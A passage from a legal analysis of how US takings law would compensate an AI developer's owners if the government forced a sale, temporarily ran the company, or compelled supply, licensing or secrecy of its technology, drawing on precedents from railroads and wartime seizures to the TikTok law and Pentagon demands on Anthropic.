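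Railroads also differed from AI developers in having a duty to serve the public. A railroad needed permission to close a line, so it had to bear some losses while it waited. An AI developer can normally withdraw a model or stop training at any time. If Congress made the example lab keep operating for six months before a transfer, the lab would lose about $6 billion at its current rate. The lab would have a stronger claim to compensation for those losses than Penn Central had, because it had never accepted a duty to keep operating.

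The railroads had operated under federal regulation for about a century, so Friendly expected them to bear its effects. He distinguished this from cases in which officials had driven down the price of a particular property shortly before taking it. Suppose an agency blacklisted the example lab, its shares fell from $500 to $300, and the government then seized it. The owners would argue for $500 billion rather than $300 billion. They would have a good case if they could show that the blacklisting was a step toward the seizure. If it was an unrelated security measure, they might have to accept the lower price.

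### Forced sale and the TikTok law

Congress can also change who owns a company without transferring anything itself. Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had to sell TikTok to an owner that no foreign adversary controlled, or the app would lose the US distribution and hosting services it needed. TikTok and ByteDance sued within weeks, arguing in part that the law took their property without compensation.

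In *TikTok v. Garland* in December 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected TikTok's argument that the law would destroy its American business and was therefore a taking regardless of the government's reasons. The court answered that ByteDance still had something to sell, either the whole of TikTok or its US business. TikTok called a sale impractical, but the court attributed much of the difficulty to China's export restrictions rather than the American law. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge, not the takings claim.

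President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while the parties negotiated. In January 2026, TikTok's US business moved to a joint venture in which the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, which many analysts thought low. Because ByteDance agreed to the deal, no court has decided whether an owner can recover the difference when a forced sale lowers the price.

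That discount could be very large for an AI company. Suppose Congress gave the example lab's owners nine months to sell, and the few buyers that regulators would approve offered only $350 a share. The owners would receive $350 billion, $150 billion less than the last market price. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, they would not have suffered a total loss, so they would have to rely on the balancing test from the Grand Central case and might well recover nothing. If Congress instead had a court transfer the lab to a named buyer for $350 billion, the owners could sue the United States for the $150 billion difference under the railroad decision.

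The government therefore has a strong financial reason to order a sale and leave the owners to arrange it. A court should look at how much choice the owners had. If officials chose the buyer or dictated the price, the order would closely resemble an appropriation for someone else, which *Cedar Point* treats as a physical taking.

Courts have long made monopolists sell parts of their businesses without compensating them, and defenders of a forced sale would cite that history. But those orders normally follow a settlement or a finding that the company broke the law. ByteDance also had less reason than a lab's American owners to expect that it could keep its American business, because the United States has often restricted trade with rival powers. If their lab had broken no law, those owners could fairly say that they had no warning of a forced sale.

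## Temporary government possession and operation

If the government needed an AI developer only during a crisis, it could run the company for a year or two and then return it. It would owe compensation for that period rather than the price of the company. Courts have considered both the rent the property could have earned and the losses the business suffered under government control. For a company that loses money, the choice between these measures can change the amount owed by tens of billions of dollars.

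### The railroads in the First World War

President Wilson took control of the country's railroads on December 28, 1917. Congress set the payment terms three months later in the Federal Control Act. The Act, quoted in *Northern Pac Ry Co v. State of North Dakota Langer*, let the President guarantee each railroad an annual sum of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. This amount was known as the standard return.

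The Marion & Rye Valley Railway, a short line, had no such agreement, and the federal Director General of railroads refused to pay it anything. A board of referees then valued six months of federal control at $14,425.94, using half the railway's average annual income. The railway sued for that amount, and in *Marion & Rye Valley Railway Co. v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court awarded it nothing.

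Federal officials had never run the railway or given it a specific instruction. It carried no troops, kept its earnings and spent them as it liked. In June 1918 the Director General's own lawyer wrote that it was "not clear" whether the railway had ever been under federal control, and released it in case it had been. Justice Brandeis reasoned that even if the President's proclamation had technically taken the railway, the owner had lost nothing of value. The President could agree to pay an owner the standard return, but an owner without an agreement had to prove what the use of its property was worth or what damage it had suffered.

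A President could similarly announce federal control of every leading AI lab and then leave most of them alone. A lab that kept its managers, customers and revenue would probably recover nothing unless it could show that federal control had caused it a loss, such as computing capacity diverted to an agency. A formula like the standard return would not help the example lab either if it had lost money in each of the three previous years.

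### How courts set a rent

When the government actually takes possession, it normally owes the rent the owner could have obtained. The Supreme Court developed this measure in disputes over buildings the military needed during the Second World War.

General Motors stored car parts in a Chicago warehouse on a twenty-year lease. In June 1942 the government took about 93,000 square feet for a year, and General Motors had to move out within days. A jury awarded it $38,597.86, roughly the rent for an empty warehouse. General Motors still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year. It also offered to prove that moving had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 of fixtures and equipment.

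In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the price a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted the space briefly and at once, not the rent of an empty building. Such a tenant would insist on recovering its moving costs, so those costs were evidence of that price. The government also had to pay separately for ruined fixtures, but not for lost goodwill or other injury to the business. The Court's main worry was that paying only empty-building rent would let the government take property for short, renewable terms and pay almost nothing for each.

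A tenant receives less compensation when the government takes its entire remaining lease. *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946) concerned a building in Salt Lake City where most tenants rented from month to month and all had leases that would end before the government's term did. The Supreme Court limited each tenant's compensation to the market value of its remaining lease minus the rent it would have paid, and excluded moving costs. One tenant received nothing because its lease ended automatically if the government took the building.

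These rules would matter to an AI developer that rents its data centers. Suppose the example lab has two years left on a lease at $4 billion a year, and the market rent has risen to $5 billion. If the government took the full two years, it would owe the lab the $2 billion difference. If it took only the first 18 months, the lab would still owe its landlord $6 billion. The government would owe the lab a market rent of about $7.5 billion, and probably more, because the lab would have to move its work elsewhere at short notice. If the lease ended on condemnation, the lab could have no claim for the data center.

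### The laundry that lost its customers

The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha on November 22, 1942, to do laundry for its personnel. Most of the family company's 180 employees stayed, and one of the three brothers who were its main owners remained as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. The Army renewed its occupation each year and returned the plant on March 23, 1946.

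In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court approved two jury awards to the company. The first was $70,000 a year in rent, or $252,000 in all, which was meant to cover taxes, insurance, normal depreciation and a return on the physical assets. The second was $45,776.03 for damage the Army had done to the plant and its machines beyond normal wear.

The company had asked instead for the fall in the property's market value between the day the Army arrived and the day it left. The Court refused because everyone had known that the occupation would be temporary, which made a lease the natural comparison. The company's measure would also leave owners with nothing if their property held its value while the government used it.

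The harder question concerned the laundry's "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and the likelihood that those customers would return. The company offered evidence that this asset had disappeared during the three and a half years of Army use, but the trial judge refused to consider that evidence. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court sent the case back for a court to decide what the temporary use of the trade routes had been worth.

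Justice Frankfurter's reasoning depended on the taking being temporary. When the government permanently takes business premises, the owner can usually move and keep its customers, so the government does not pay for the loss of customers. The Kimball family's money was tied up in a plant that the Army might return at the end of any year. If they had opened a second laundry, they could have ended up with two plants and only enough work for one. "There was nothing it could do, therefore, but wait," Frankfurter wrote of the company. Compensation depends on what the owner has lost, so it did not matter that the Army had no use for the customers.

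The Court required the company to prove with "solid evidence" that a buyer would have paid something for the customer base, and it limited recovery to the value of controlling that base during the occupation. One way to measure that value was to estimate how much the customers would have added to profits in each of those years. The government argued that the customers had added nothing. The laundry's average earnings of $39,375 were about 6% of the company's $650,000 valuation of its physical property, which the government considered an ordinary return. But the government's own experts valued the property at much less, which put the return at about 9%. The Court left that dispute to the trial court.

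Justice Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the Army "never used" the trade routes. He also thought the majority had abandoned the *General Motors* rule against paying for goodwill. The result is odd, since the Army might have owed nothing for the customers if it had taken the plant permanently. But Frankfurter's distinction makes sense for an AI developer. If an agency took over the example lab's data centers for 18 months and cut off its customers, the lab could hardly build a second set while waiting to get the first back.

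### Who bears the losses of a seized coal mine

The laundry dispute left open what happens when a business loses money under government control. The Supreme Court took up that question two years later in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951).

On May 1, 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of coal mines to prevent a nationwide strike. Mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property". The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October 12, and the mine lost $36,128.96 during that time. The Court of Claims, which then heard claims for money against the United States, awarded the company only $2,241.26, the extra cost of improved benefits for the miners that a wartime labor board had called for. Pewee accepted the award, but the government appealed.

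All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the government had taken the mine. They split 4–1–4 over the money.

Justice Black, joined by Justices Frankfurter, Douglas and Jackson, reasoned that the government, like any other business owner, keeps the profits of a business it chooses to run and so must also bear the losses. The only exception was an agreement that it would do neither. He considered it "immaterial" that the mine might have lost even more without the seizure. He treated losses from the government's operation as separate from rent, so an owner could in principle claim both.

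Justice Reed warned that this rule would have "disastrous consequences" when the government had to take over businesses with a long history of losses. He based compensation on what the owner had lost because of the taking, so an owner whose mine would have lost the same amount anyway was owed nothing. In his view, the government should pay only if its own decisions had added to the losses or if the business would not have operated without the seizure. The improved benefits had added to the losses, so Reed voted to uphold the award.

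Justice Burton and three other justices would have awarded nothing, because Pewee had not shown that anyone would have rented the mine or that the improved benefits left the company worse off. Pewee might have had to grant those benefits anyway to end the strike.

Reed's opinion is probably the law, although Black's is the best known of the three. Only four justices supported Black's rule. Pewee had not appealed, so the Court did not need to decide whether the company could recover the rest of its losses. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that when no opinion has a majority, the holding is the position of the justices who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. Reed's grounds were narrower than Black's.

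The government seized the same mine three more times between November 1943 and June 1947, and the mine lost $71,740.30 over those periods. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1958), the Court of Claims awarded the company only the $4,145.48 that government directives had added to its costs, plus interest. The court noted that this was the one measure on which five justices had agreed and called it "the law which controls this case". The Federal Circuit treats the old Court of Claims' decisions as binding, so a lab's owners would have to get around this ruling or persuade the Supreme Court to adopt Black's view.

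### Eighteen months of federal operation

Suppose the government runs the example lab for 18 months, and the lab's losses rise from $12 billion a year to $15 billion. It loses $22.5 billion in that time, compared with the $18 billion it would have lost under its owners.

| Opinion | Rule | What the government owes for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The operator bears all the losses | $22.5 billion |
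| Reed | The government bears only the losses it caused | $4.5 billion |
| Burton | The owner must prove a rental value or a loss that the government caused | Nothing without that proof |

These figures apply only if the lab covered the losses with its own money. If the Treasury paid the bills as they arrived, the owners would have no operating losses to recover.

Reed's figure would be the most disputed, because it depends on what would have happened without the seizure. If a general rise in chip prices caused $1 billion of the annual increase, the government would owe $3 billion. If the owners could prove that they had been about to cut losses to $10 billion a year, it would owe $7.5 billion. Both sides would need expert witnesses to estimate how the company would have performed over those 18 months under its owners, and even AI companies' own forecasts are often wrong.

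The government would also argue that some of the lab's spending was an investment. Pewee's extra payments to its miners gave the company nothing lasting, but an AI lab that spends more on training may have a better model at the end. If the owners got that model back, the government would ask a court to subtract its value from their compensation. It could cite *Midwest Motor Express v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, in which a federal commission valued the government's use of a trucking company's property at $44,054.34, then subtracted the $21,012.57 of operating profit that had stayed in the business.

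The terms of the seizure could also matter. Under the 1943 orders, a mining company's president became "operating manager for the United States" unless he objected within ten days. Under the regulations, the mine did not operate at the government's expense unless an official directed otherwise in writing. A regulation is not an agreement, but even Black would let an owner accept the losses expressly or by implication. The lab's executives would therefore be wise to object in writing before following federal orders, so that their compliance is less likely to be read as acceptance.

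### What rent would cover for an AI company

The owners could also ask for rent, which might exceed the losses. However, they would have to prove the amount, and Pewee never did. In 1958 the Court of Claims concluded that nobody would have rented a mine whose workers were on strike and which needed expensive repairs, especially for a short time.

The example lab would have better evidence for some of its assets. Companies rent AI chips by the hour and pay for model access by usage, so a court could begin with those prices. The lab as a whole is much harder to price. If a court gave the owners an 8% annual return on the $500 billion value of their shares, the rent would be $40 billion a year, or $60 billion for the 18 months. But few tenants would pay that rent, because they would already be spending $52 billion a year to take in $40 billion of revenue, and they would hand the lab back before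 most of the expected profits arrived.

The government would therefore say that the fair rent was close to zero. The owners' best answer is that a lease also needs a willing landlord, and nobody would lease out a leading AI lab for nothing. *General Motors* partly supports them, since it let a court consider the costs an owner would insist on recovering before agreeing to a short lease. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of harm.

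Rent normally covers depreciation. Laundry machines wear out over many years, but an AI model may lose most of its commercial value in months. Suppose the government held the lab's best model until a newer one replaced it, and the model would have earned $10 billion after running costs in that time. Returning the model would give the owners almost nothing, so a court should treat this as close to a permanent taking and include most of the $10 billion in the rent.

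**Lost customers.** *Kimball Laundry* would help the lab most if the government used the lab's computing capacity for itself and shut off outside customers. The Court noted that a customer base can have value even when the business as a whole loses money. Suppose $30 billion of the lab's $52 billion in annual spending goes to serving customers. Its $40 billion in annual revenue would then leave $10 billion a year for research and other costs, or $15 billion over 18 months. The lab could claim roughly that much at most for its lost customers, and the court would subtract anything already covered by the rent for the chips and models. If the government kept serving customers and passed the revenue on to the lab, this claim would mostly disappear.

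If a government takeover drove away the lab's researchers, the lab might argue that it should be paid for losing them, just as the Army had to pay for unusual damage to the machinery in *Kimball Laundry*. This argument is weak because researchers, unlike machines, are not the company's property. A buyer might well pay less for a lab that had lost its best people, but *Kimball Laundry* limits payment for such intangible value to the period of government control.

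The owners' largest loss could come from rivals moving ahead while the government runs the lab. If the lab's shares were worth $500 billion when the government arrived and $300 billion when it left, the owners would want the $200 billion difference. The Supreme Court rejected this before-and-after measure in *Kimball Laundry*. But the same decision recognized a taking when a seizure has the "inevitable effect" of depriving an owner of its going-concern value, so the owners could argue that the government had permanently destroyed part of the business. They would still have to prove that federal control, rather than ordinary competition, had put the lab behind.

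The law of temporary takings developed around property that was still useful when the government returned it. It works reasonably well for chips and buildings, but it leaves the owners of an AI lab with most of the risk that the company will never regain its competitive position. The longer the government kept control, the stronger the owners' case would be for treating the seizure as permanent.

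### Current statutes that promise payment

Several statutes still let the federal government take temporary possession of private facilities. The main ones are the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* and *Industrial mobilization* provisions, the communications powers in Title 47 of the Code, and a wartime law on factories reproduced by FindLaw.

| Statute | When it applies | What the government may use | Payment |
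|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company refuses or fails to fill a priority order for military or atomic energy supplies, even in peacetime | A plant, mine or other facility | "Fair and just compensation" as rental |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | A company refuses a military order during war or when war is imminent | A plant that can make arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies | "A fair and just rental" |
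| 50 U.S.C. 82 | War, even if the company has refused nothing | Any factory | Just compensation |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | War, threat of war, disaster or another national emergency | Radio stations and certain transmitting devices | Just compensation |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | War or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | Just compensation |

Congress wrote these laws for factories and telephone lines, and whether any of them authorizes seizing an AI company is a separate dispute. The government's best textual argument may come from 50 U.S.C. 82, which defines a factory to include a building used for "any process" and so might cover a data center. The communications statute would more naturally cover the networks that connect a data center to its users than the models inside it.

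The word "rental" in the first two statutes suggests the measure used in *General Motors* and *Kimball Laundry* rather than Black's rule on losses. The government could argue that it owes rent only for buildings and machines, since neither statute mentions customers or intangible assets. But a statute cannot reduce what the Constitution requires, so the owners could still sue for more.

Under the other two statutes, the President sets the compensation. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it under the communications statute or 50% under the factory law, and can sue for the rest. If the President valued 18 months' use of the example lab at $20 billion, owners who rejected that figure would receive $15 billion or $10 billion before the lawsuit. Under the communications statute, Congress would first have to appropriate the money. A lab losing $15 billion a year could run short of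 cash while it waited.

Congress has also written temporary possession into licensing laws. The U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* provision lets the government operate licensed nuclear facilities after Congress declares a war or national emergency, and requires it to pay just compensation. The federal law on licensed power projects, in the U.S. Code (2015), lets the President take possession of a project for the safety of the United States and has the licensing commission set the payment for its use. Congress could put a similar clause in a licensing law for frontier AI developers. Including a formula for rent would avoid much of the argument over what 18 months' use of an AI lab is worth.

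## Orders to supply, license or keep technology secret

The government can get much of what it wants from an AI developer without taking over its facilities. It can order the company to sell to it, use the company's inventions without permission, or forbid the company to reveal them. Congress has set a different payment rule for each power, and most would cost the government far less than a seizure.

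### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President three main powers, as Rozenshtein explains. He can make a company fill defense orders before any others, which for an AI developer would mean serving the Pentagon before other customers of an existing service. He can make a company accept a contract it does not want. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. Agencies routinely use the priority power, but they have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government used it to ration metals such as aluminum and copper. A company that willfully disobeys an order commits a crime.

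The Act no longer lets the government requisition property. That power expired in 1953, along with the power to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. To take a developer's data centers or model weights, officials would need another statute or a very broad reading of the Act's allocation power.

The remaining powers are temporary, and Congress let them lapse in October and November 2025. They were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law moved the date to December 11, as the Congressional Record (2026) shows. The law took effect in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). On December 11, the President will lose the power to issue new orders unless Congress acts again.

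The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few sections of the Act never expire. One protects companies from liability for obeying orders, and another bars price controls unless Congress approves them separately.

Congress may also narrow the Act when renewing it. H.R. 7688, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would limit the President's control of the general civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

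### The price of a rated order

Officials call an order with priority status a rated order. The Act contains no formula for its price, but it forbids suppliers to charge more for a rated order than for comparable orders, or to impose different terms. The regulations normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The buyer therefore usually pays the supplier's regular price.

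Where there is no usual price, the two sides negotiate. In March 2020, President Trump directed officials to use the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The Department of Health and Human Services then announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 of them, or about $16,300 each. General Motors had already begun preparing to make ventilators, so no court had to decide whether a carmaker could refuse.

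If the government paid less than the market price, a developer could rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New River Collieries Company* (1923). Between September 1919 and February 1921, the Navy requisitioned more than 60,000 tons of the company's coal at Hampton Roads, Virginia, under a wartime statute. The company rejected the price the President set, so it took 75% of that amount and sued for the rest of what it said it was owed. Export buyers were paying considerably more than domestic ones, and the company could have sold the coal to them.

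The Court awarded the export price. It held that where a market price exists at the time and place of the taking, "that price is just compensation", and that courts rather than the President decide the amount. The government had wanted to show the coal's production cost and a reasonable profit, but the Court considered both irrelevant. It also disregarded the prices in contracts for future delivery, because the Navy had taken coal that was ready to sell.

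AI developers also sell the same service at several prices. Suppose a rated order takes a tenth of the example lab's capacity for a year. Customers would have paid $4 billion for that capacity on demand, or $3 billion under long-term contracts. If the government paid $3 billion, the lab could claim the other $1 billion, but it would have to prove that it could have sold all of that capacity at the on-demand price. The Navy's coal was less than 0.2% of the 36 million tons sold on the open market, too little to affect the price. Selling a tenth of a leading lab's capacity on demand might lower the on-demand price.

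The government might instead point to discounts it has received. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced deals for OpenAI and Anthropic to supply products to federal agencies for $1 per agency. A court should be reluctant to treat a promotional offer as the market price of a large compelled order, since the developer could have sold the same capacity to businesses for far more. But a developer that signs a contract at a low price without objecting will find it hard to argue later that the government took anything.

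### The demands on Anthropic

Hegseth's February threat against Anthropic followed a change in Pentagon policy. The department had accepted the company's ban on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Officials then warned Anthropic's chief executive that they could invoke the Act to use the software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

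Rozenshtein's analysis depends on which of two things the government was demanding. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, officials would argue that the product was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

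The other possibility was an order to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, although the FBI relied on a weaker statute.

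The two demands may be hard to separate in practice. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic would have had to create new models to satisfy the Pentagon, because its training process builds values into Claude. But the law firm Jones Walker points out that Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, a version fine-tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions. The government could therefore argue that adapting models for its agencies is a service Anthropic already provides.

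What the government would owe depends on the same distinction. The table also includes a demand for a copy of the weights to run on government servers.

| Demand | What the developer could probably claim |
|---|---|
| Priority access to the existing model | The usual price |
| The existing model without usage limits | The price of an unrestricted license, if that is higher |
| A retrained model | The cost of the work and of the computing capacity it used, if the contract price did not cover them |
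| A copy of the weights | The value of a license, plus any loss of exclusivity the developer could prove |

An order to drop the usage limits would conflict with Anthropic's principles more than it would reduce its income, and the Takings Clause does not compensate a company for having to serve a purpose it rejects. To be compensated, Anthropic would need evidence that unrestricted access sells for a higher price, and the best evidence would probably come from its competitors. Rozenshtein reports that other leading developers had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had agreed to them for classified work as well. If they charged no extra for "any lawful use", Anthropic would have little to recover.

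Retraining is harder to price because nobody sells a made-to-order version of a competitor's model. In *New River*, the Court ignored production costs only because the coal had a clear market price, so costs would matter more here. Suppose an agency paid the example lab $400 million to retrain a model, and the work used $500 million of computing capacity and $100 million of staff time. The lab could claim the $200 million shortfall.

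The company would have a stronger claim for the computing capacity than for the staff time, because courts are reluctant to treat labor as property. In *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court rejected a takings claim by jailed witnesses whom the government paid $1 a day, reasoning that giving evidence is a public duty. Nobody has a comparable duty to retrain an AI model, but the case shows that the government does not automatically owe market wages when it compels work.

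The delay to the lab's own next model might cost it more than the retraining itself. A court would probably reject a separate claim for lost profits, so the lab should argue instead that any willing seller would have included the cost of delay in its price. The tenant in *General Motors* could similarly use its moving costs as evidence of a fair rent.

A government demand for the model's weights would give the developer its strongest takings claim, because the developer would lose control over a trade secret. Paying the normal usage fee would not settle that claim, since the fee covers answers from the model, not a copy of it.

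### Customers and cloud partners

An order that gives the government priority may leave other customers with nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why those customers usually cannot recover their losses. When the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, Omnia lost its right to 18,000 tons of cheap steel plate, a loss it put at $990,000. The government had told the steelmaker not to honor the contract and threatened to take over the plant if it tried.

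The Court agreed that the contract was property, but found that the government had never acquired it. If the steelmaker had failed to deliver, the government would have enforced the requisition statute rather than Omnia's contract. If the government had failed to pay, the steelmaker could have demanded just compensation rather than Omnia's low price. The contract was therefore "not appropriated but ended". The justices also worried that ruling otherwise would be expensive. During the war, the government had taken over railroads, shipyards, telephone lines and the output of many factories, and it would have owed money on every contract those businesses could no longer perform.

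The result changes if the government takes the customer's place in a contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court found that the government had taken over a buyer's rights under a shipbuilding contract, including the benefit of money the buyer had already paid, and so owed the buyer compensation.

Suppose a cloud company sells $10 billion of access to the example lab's models each year and keeps 20%. If a federal order diverts the capacity behind those sales to the government, the cloud company loses $2 billion a year. Under *Omnia*, it recovers nothing, even though the government pays the lab full price for the same capacity. Some cloud companies also own shares in AI developers. The government would pay them for those shares if it took them, but they would still have no claim for lost sales.

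The lab could bear the loss if the government took the cloud company's chips. Suppose the lab's contract lets it use those chips for $1 billion a year less than the market rate. If the contract gives it exclusive use of particular machines in a particular building, the lab can argue that it holds a lease, which is property the government must pay for. If the contract only entitles it to a certain amount of computing capacity, the lab is in much the same position as Omnia and loses the discount without compensation.

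An order to pool chips among several developers could be even harder to challenge. During the First World War, the government made coal shippers pool their coal to speed up deliveries. One shipper lost money because officials were slow to credit it for its coal while prices fell. In *Atwater & Co. v. United States* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the delays were not a taking and that the government had not implicitly promised to cover the losses. By that reasoning, a developer that received its share of a chip pool two months late would probably have no claim for the delay.

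### Lawsuits over a compelled product

Disappointed customers might sue the developer instead of the government. The Defense Production Act provides that nobody is liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out an award of about $24.5 million to an airline whose jets the manufacturer had delivered late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the manufacturer could rely on informal government requests to put military work first, as well as on formal orders. A developer that obeyed a written order would have a stronger defense.

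The shield does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that pays a claim anyway. The Supreme Court held this in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), a case about Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The government had used the Act to make chemical companies produce it to military specifications. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over their illnesses, and the companies settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of the settlement and another manufacturer, Wm. T. Thompson, paid about $3.1 million. Both asked the government to reimburse these payments and their legal costs.

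The Court ruled against the manufacturers by six votes to two. They had argued that by imposing its own specifications, the government guaranteed that following them would be safe. The Court answered that such a guarantee means only that the contractor can make an acceptable product, not that outsiders will never sue. It also declined to infer a promise of reimbursement, because federal law generally forbids officials to make open-ended spending commitments that Congress hasn't funded. Justice Breyer, dissenting, wanted the companies to have a chance to prove that the government had implicitly accepted the risk when it compelled them to produce the herbicide.

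*Hercules* was a contract case, so it does not strictly decide whether such losses could be part of just compensation. But courts measure compensation as of the date of the taking, and losses from a lawsuit fifteen years later would be very hard to include. If the Pentagon compelled the example lab to supply a model for targeting, and the lab later paid $2 billion to settle claims from people the targeting had harmed, it would probably bear that cost itself. The lab should therefore ask for a written promise of indemnity before it delivers anything. A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets agencies make such promises for unusually hazardous defense work.

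### Use of patents and copyrights without permission

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government can use a patented invention without an order, and the patent owner cannot obtain an injunction. The owner can instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", which usually means the royalty a willing licensee would have paid.

The statute also covers contractors that use an invention for the government with its authorization or consent. An agency could therefore tell a rival to use the example lab's patented training method, and the lab could sue only the United States. If other companies pay the lab 2% of their revenue to use the method, and the rival earned $5 billion from the government work, the lab could claim about $100 million. It could not claim more even if the method had saved the government more than that. In *Leesona Corp. v. United States* (1979), the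 Court of Claims compared the government's use of a patent to taking a license by eminent domain. It therefore based payment on the owner's loss and refused to multiply the damages, which a court could do in a private infringement suit.

A parallel provision covers copyrighted works, which could include the parts of a developer's source code that people wrote. Recoveries can be small even when the copying is extensive. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, the Navy installed a German company's graphics program on more than 400,000 computers without licensing those copies. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400 because it based the price on the few hundred people who had used the program. An agency that copied an AI developer's code to thousands of servers but seldom ran it would likewise argue that it should pay based on use.

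Section 1498 applies to patented inventions, which are normally no longer secret. Congress later extended it to plant varieties and computer chip layouts, but never to trade secrets. The owner of secret model weights must therefore show that the weights are property and that the government took them, whereas a patent owner only has to prove that its patent is valid and that the government used the invention.

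### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government can also stop an inventor from telling anyone about an invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. An applicant who violates an order can lose the patent and be imprisoned for up to two years. In recent years, roughly 6,000 orders have been in force at a time, many of them on inventions that the government had funded.

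Unlike most secrecy rules, this one comes with a right to compensation. The procedure in 35 U.S.C. 183 works as follows:

1. The patent office tells the applicant that it would grant the patent if there were no secrecy order. The right to claim begins then and lasts until six years after the patent finally issues.
2. The applicant asks the agency that wanted the order to pay for the damage secrecy has caused, for the government's own use of the invention, or for both.
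3. The agency can agree on a full settlement. If the two sides cannot agree, it may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers just.
4. The applicant can then sue for the rest in the Court of Federal Claims or its local federal district court.

Applicants who do not ask the agency first can still sue once they have their patent.

Proving damage is difficult because the order prevents the applicant from gathering evidence. An inventor who cannot describe an invention to potential buyers cannot get offers for it, and the government will say that any estimate of lost sales is guesswork. An applicant who seeks payment for government use must also show that the use resulted from the disclosure in the application. The agency can answer that its own researchers had the same idea, and the records that would settle the question may be classified.

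The reported cases show these problems. Otto Halpern, who had invented a way to hide objects from radar, first had to establish that a court could hear his claim. In 1958, a federal appeals court rejected the government's argument that secrecy made a trial impossible and allowed a closed trial. In *Constant v. United States* (1982), the Claims Court rejected the claim of an inventor who could not prove that the order had caused him actual rather than speculative losses. More recently, a Michigan couple who had applied to patent a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force and settled for tens of thousands of dollars.

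A large AI developer would have better evidence of its losses than most inventors. Suppose the example lab applied to patent a training method, received a secrecy order and had to cancel a signed agreement to license the method for $300 million a year. The agreement would show what the lab had lost. If there were no agreement, the government would argue that the lab had suffered little or no damage, because it could probably still use the method in its own data centers.

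The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications, so a developer can avoid it by not applying for a patent, but would then lose the Act's special right to compensation. If Congress ordered developers to keep unpatented research secret, developers seeking compensation would have to bring an ordinary takings claim against what looks like a restriction on use.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress went much further with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred all fissionable material in the United States to a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, including material that companies or universities might produce later. The Act also canceled patents on inventions useful only for producing such material or making atomic weapons, and barred new ones. Congress promised just compensation to private owners of the material and the canceled patents.

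Congress later relaxed the monopoly, letting companies own nuclear reactors under license from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. The Act still bans patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and requires payment for any patents it revokes.

Under the current Act, a Patent Compensation Board considers patent claims for royalties, compensation and awards. In setting a royalty, officials consider how important and original the invention was and the extent to which federal money paid for it. They may also consider what the owner spent on developing or buying it. For other property, the government sets the amount under 42 U.S.C. 2221. An owner who rejects that amount receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest, as under the Invention Secrecy Act.

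The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues, who held an American patent on using slow neutrons to make radioactive substances. The process was fundamental to producing plutonium during the war. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for the rights, a small fraction of the roughly $2 billion it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

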